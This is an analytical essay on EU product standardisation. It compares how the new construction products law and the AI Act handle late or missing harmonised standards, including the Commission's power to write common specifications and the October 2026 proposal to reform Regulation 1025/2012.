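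Article 11 addresses the problem in the German cases. Member states still may not add their own tests for products covered by a mandatory standard. But if the standard leaves out something urgently needed to protect health, safety or the environment, a state can now ask the Commission to authorise a national rule. The Commission has six months to propose authorisation or explain its refusal. It can authorise the rule only if, among other conditions, the rule would not seriously obstruct the single market and no standard is due to fill the gap within a year.

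A German limit on emissions from wood flooring might have qualified, and the Commission would have had to answer Germany within six months instead of the 17 it took. The AI Act gives governments no comparable way to add a missing test for bias.

The new law brings construction closer to the AI Act in one respect. Under Article 7, the Commission can set requirements for the products themselves, for instance on safety, and request voluntary standards that carry a presumption of conformity. Performance tests remain compulsory, because legislators wanted a single method for each property across the EU. They evidently did not think compulsory use had caused the backlog.

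### When the Commission may write the test itself

Under Article 6, the Commission can write its own specification for measuring a product only if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline or delivered a text that does not comply. The deadline can be at most three years after they accept the request. The Commission also cannot replace a standard that it made mandatory, without restrictions, in the previous five years.

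A specification written by the Commission is as compulsory as a standard, but member states have more control over it. Their committee can only advise on making a standard mandatory, whereas it can block a specification. Legislators seem to have trusted the Commission more to review standards than to write specifications. If the standards bodies later deliver a suitable standard, the Commission must repeal its specification.

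The fallback in Article 6 deals with standards bodies that fail to deliver, but the Commission can use it only after making a new request. It did not make one for cement until 2025, so Article 6 would not have solved the problem quickly.

### Renewing the old requests, one product family at a time

The Commission is replacing the outdated mandates through the "CPR acquis process" ("acquis" is EU jargon for the existing body of law). It began this work in 2020, and its *(First) CPR Working Plan for 2026-2029* (2025) sets out the steps.

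For each family of products, such as cement or floorings, a group of national experts, standards bodies, companies and other interested parties decides which products to cover. It then tries to agree on the properties manufacturers will declare, the test methods, and any classes or minimum levels. The Commission turns the result into a standardisation request and puts it to a vote of the member states. Drafting under the new request starts only after the vote.

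This should prevent many of the faults that led to refusals, because countries have to state what they need before the committee writes its text. But progress has been slow. By December 2025 the Commission had adopted three requests, covering 21 harmonised standards, and was preparing four more. The EU had 444 cited construction standards in 2019, so 21 is roughly 5% of that number, although a new standard may combine or split old ones.

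The table gives the Commission's dates for some of the families. The Commission describes all of them as indicative.

| Product family | Vote on the request | Standards due | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precast concrete | Q2 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q4 2025, under the 2011 law |
| Structural metal products | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026, under the 2011 law |
| Cement | Q3 2025 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
| Flat glass | Q1 2026 | 2028 | 2029 |
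| Thermal insulation | Q3 2026 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Fire alarms and firefighting equipment | Q3 2027 | No date | No date |
| Membranes | No date; preparation starts in 2028 | No date | No date |

On this timetable, cement makers could use the new standards from the end of 2027 but would not have to until late 2028. By then the 2011 edition would have lasted 17 years. For alkali-activated cements, which CEN had declined to cover, the European Commission planned to ask for European assessment documents in early 2026 and for a standard at the end of 2027.

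Fire alarms will take longer. If the standards bodies accept a request in late 2027 and use the full three years, they will deliver in 2030. The standard for fire alarm sounders that was still on the Commission's list in 2023 dates from 2001.

The plan also covers two gaps that earlier disputes exposed. The Commission intended to request in 2026 more methods for measuring dangerous substances, which could eventually include the emissions test that Germany wanted for floors. It plans to request a European fire test for façades in 2027, ten years after the Grenfell Tower fire.

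Manufacturers continue to follow the 2011 law until the new standards for their product family become mandatory. Lawmakers allowed the old and new laws to overlap until January 2040. Some product families will need much of that time, since the Commission does not plan to start work on electrical cables until 2029.

Under the plan, requests don't renew automatically. A new cycle begins when member states and others see a need for it, so the new requests could go out of date as the old ones did. Legislators did add a way to notice the problem sooner by requiring the Commission to report on progress every year, including how long it takes to assess standards and what share it rejects. The first report is due at the end of 2026.

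### The AI Act's fallback

Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission write "common specifications" for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. As in construction, the Commission must first have requested a standard, and it can act if the standards bodies refused, missed the deadline or departed from the request. Under the AI Act, it can also act if the standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. In every case, there must also be no cited standard for the requirements concerned and none expected "within a reasonable period", which the Act does not define.

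A system that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard. Following the specification is optional, but a provider that uses another method must justify that its solution is at least equivalent. The Commission has to consult the Act's advisory forum, and member states can block the text. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the specification.

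The table compares this with the two fallbacks in the construction law and with one that negotiators agreed for other product laws in June 2026.

| Law | Extra grounds, besides refusal, lateness or a text that departs from the request | Existing standards that rule it out | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction, performance tests | None | One made mandatory in the past five years without restrictions | Compulsory |
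| Construction, product requirements | None | One already cited or expected within a reasonable period | Optional, with presumption |
| AI Act | Standard neglects fundamental rights | One already cited or expected within a reasonable period | Optional, but other methods need justification |
| Other product laws (2026 agreement) | Standard does not satisfy the legal requirements; for four years, also lack of cooperation by international bodies | One already cited or expected within a reasonable period | Optional, with presumption |

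When legislators postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, they gave the lack of common specifications as one reason, and there is no sign that the Commission has adopted any since. The condition that standards be late is met, because CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline. The citation of EN 18286 does not prevent the Commission from adopting specifications either, because that standard covers quality management under Article 17.

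The "reasonable period" condition is harder to meet. The drafts on risk management and human oversight have reached public enquiry, so the Commission can plausibly expect to cite them in 2027. It would have a better case for writing its own specifications on datasets and bias, where the drafts were still in development in July. But its standardisation request expires in February 2027. If the Commission issues a new one with new deadlines, CEN and CENELEC could argue that they are no longer late.

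Article 41 also covers general-purpose models. The Commission cannot use it there until it has requested standards for them.

### Extending the fallback to other products

On 21 May 2025 the European Commission proposed adding common specifications to a range of other product laws. Negotiators agreed on a text on 9 June 2026, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 26 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026). The Parliament and the Council still had to adopt it formally after that. The package amends six regulations and 13 directives, on products such as lifts, radio equipment and protective clothing.

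The agreement calls common specifications "an exceptional fall-back solution", and its conditions for using them closely resemble those in the AI Act. The main new element is a last-resort clause for when international standards bodies will not cooperate and the European organisations therefore cannot adopt a relevant international standard. The Commission may then write a specification without requesting a standard first, but it must publish its reasons in a report to the member states and request a standard within six months. If the member states' committee gives no opinion, the Commission cannot go ahead. The clause expires after 48 months.

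Negotiators were probably thinking of the dispute over free access to standards. ISO and IEC are already in court to stop the Commission from releasing their texts, and if they lose, they could refuse to let CEN and CENELEC turn those texts into EU standards. The clause would give manufacturers a specification to use in the meantime, although that specification could not simply copy the international standard.

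The Swedish National Board of Trade warned in *Common Specifications* that extending the fallback before the wider reform of standardisation could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. The negotiators partly accepted this argument. They made the last-resort clause temporary because a revision of the general rules was on its way.

### The proposal of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed replacing Regulation 1025/2012, on which both the construction law and the AI Act depend. In June, the Parliament's research service had noted that delays in setting standards were already on a list of ten "terrible" barriers to the single market (EPRS, 2026). Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, had told a hearing in March that standards should be available when needed, "especially in fast moving sectors" (EESC, *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework*,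 2026).

The proposal would set clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests and clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). It would also let standards organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI contribute to urgent or highly specialised technical work, which could help where a committee is as short of experts as JTC 21.

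Companies could also use interim documents to support a claim of conformity before the full standard is finished. JTC 21 might then release an agreed text on logging before it settled the argument over bias. This would give providers earlier guidance, but companies would build their systems around a text that could acquire legal weight without going through the full process.

Other provisions respond to complaints about access. European and national standards bodies would have to do more to secure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and would face new transparency and accountability requirements. Those requirements could end the dispute over who sits on JTC 21 if legislators make them cover experts' employers. The Commission also wants to put standards developed under EU law in free repositories, following the court rulings on access.

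*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists a chief standardisation officer and a centre of excellence among the proposal's main elements. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and supports the reform.

The Commission estimates that its measures would cut the average time needed for a standard from six years to four. *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento* (Bonini, 2026) reports expected savings of €300 million a year.

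The four-year target depends heavily on the Commission's speed. If drafting still took 3.1 years, the other steps, which now take three years, would have to fit into 0.9 years. A six-month limit on assessment, as in the construction law, would save only about five months. To meet the target, the Commission therefore needs to write its requests much faster or the standards bodies need to draft faster, and probably both.

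Deadlines for the standards bodies are unlikely to achieve this alone. JTC 21 had deadlines and missed them, partly because some of the questions had no agreed answer. *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025), from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, argued that the main problems were in how the existing Regulation had come to be implemented, including delays in citation, rather than in the law itself. DIGITALEUROPE's members would benefit from faster citation, but the Commission's figures partly support the argument, since they show that the Commission's own steps take about 2.6 years.

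EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a press release from the small-business association SMEunited, warned that the proposal could limit small firms' role to standards that support EU legislation, when most standards have other purposes. In early December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation, welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of small firms.

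The proposal has no legal force until the Parliament and the Council adopt it. They took nearly 13 months to agree on the 2025 proposal for common specifications. At that pace, they would agree on this one in late October 2027, about five weeks before the AI Act's rules for recruitment and other Annex III systems begin to apply. The first AI standards will be finished or overdue by then, so the new rules would matter more for second editions and for any standards on general-purpose models.

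### Should the Commission write specifications itself?

There is little evidence so far that the fallback gives the Commission leverage over CEN and CENELEC, though supporters can argue that the risk of losing a subject gives both bodies a reason to accept requests and meet deadlines. When the AI standards missed the August 2025 deadline, legislators postponed the rules and the Commission wrote no specifications. CEN and CENELEC did introduce their shortcuts about six weeks later, perhaps partly because they feared a common specification. For alkali-activated cement, the Commission turned to assessment documents. Standards bodies that have watched both cases may conclude that the Commission is reluctant to write rules itself.

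A better argument for a common specification is that it gives companies something definite to follow if a standard is late. It would be most useful to providers of face-recognition systems, which could avoid paying a notified body by following it.

The fallback also makes it clearer who is responsible. The Commission publishes its implementing acts free of charge, member states vote on them, and someone harmed by a bad rule knows which institution wrote it. This partly meets BEUC's objection to private bodies defining fundamental rights. Officials may still rely on outside help, so the June 2026 agreement calls on the Commission to disclose information about contractors who help draft the acts.

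The first objection to having the Commission write a specification on bias is that it would probably have to hire some of the specialists that JTC 21 is already short of. They would still have no agreed measure of fairness to write down. The Commission could impose a measure faster than a committee could agree on one, but it might choose the wrong one.

Common specifications are also harder to align with international standards. Many European standards start as ISO or IEC texts, so a company can often use one test in several markets. The Commission cannot freely copy those texts into publicly available law. Kommerskollegium considers the copyright question unresolved and wants a solution that keeps common specifications both accessible and internationally compatible. Otherwise, officials might have to write a different test, and exporters would have to run both. This problem matters more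 for logging, where JTC 21 still works with ISO and IEC, than for AI risk management, where the international standards did not fit the Act anyway.

A specification written by officials also loses the benefits of consensus. The Commission has to consult interested parties but does not have to resolve their objections, and a test that nobody tried to run before adoption may not work. The German occupational safety body KAN was critical of common specifications in October 2024, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. The consumer organisation ANEC, which has gained a real voice in JTC 21, does not want speed to weaken inclusiveness. In CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, it asks for a permanent team of specialists inside the Commission to replace the HAS consultants. Such a team would improve the review of standards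 even if the Commission never wrote its own specifications.

The Commission's roles also conflict. It judges whether a standard complies with the request, and a negative judgment can allow it to substitute its own text. The member states' power to block that text is the main protection against abuse. The Commission has rarely tried to take over the drafting, so excessive caution looks like a greater risk than abuse for now.

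The fallback is easiest to use on subjects with settled techniques, such as the format of a log, where a late standard is mostly an administrative failure. Public responsibility matters more on bias, where the technique is least settled. The new construction law divides that work sensibly, since the committee proposes methods and levels and the Commission decides on the levels. Article 41 of the AI Act allows common specifications on individual requirements, so the Commission could perhaps set the acceptable gap between groups and leave the test procedure to JTC 21. But it can do so only after the standards have failed, and by then providers may already have chosen their own gap.
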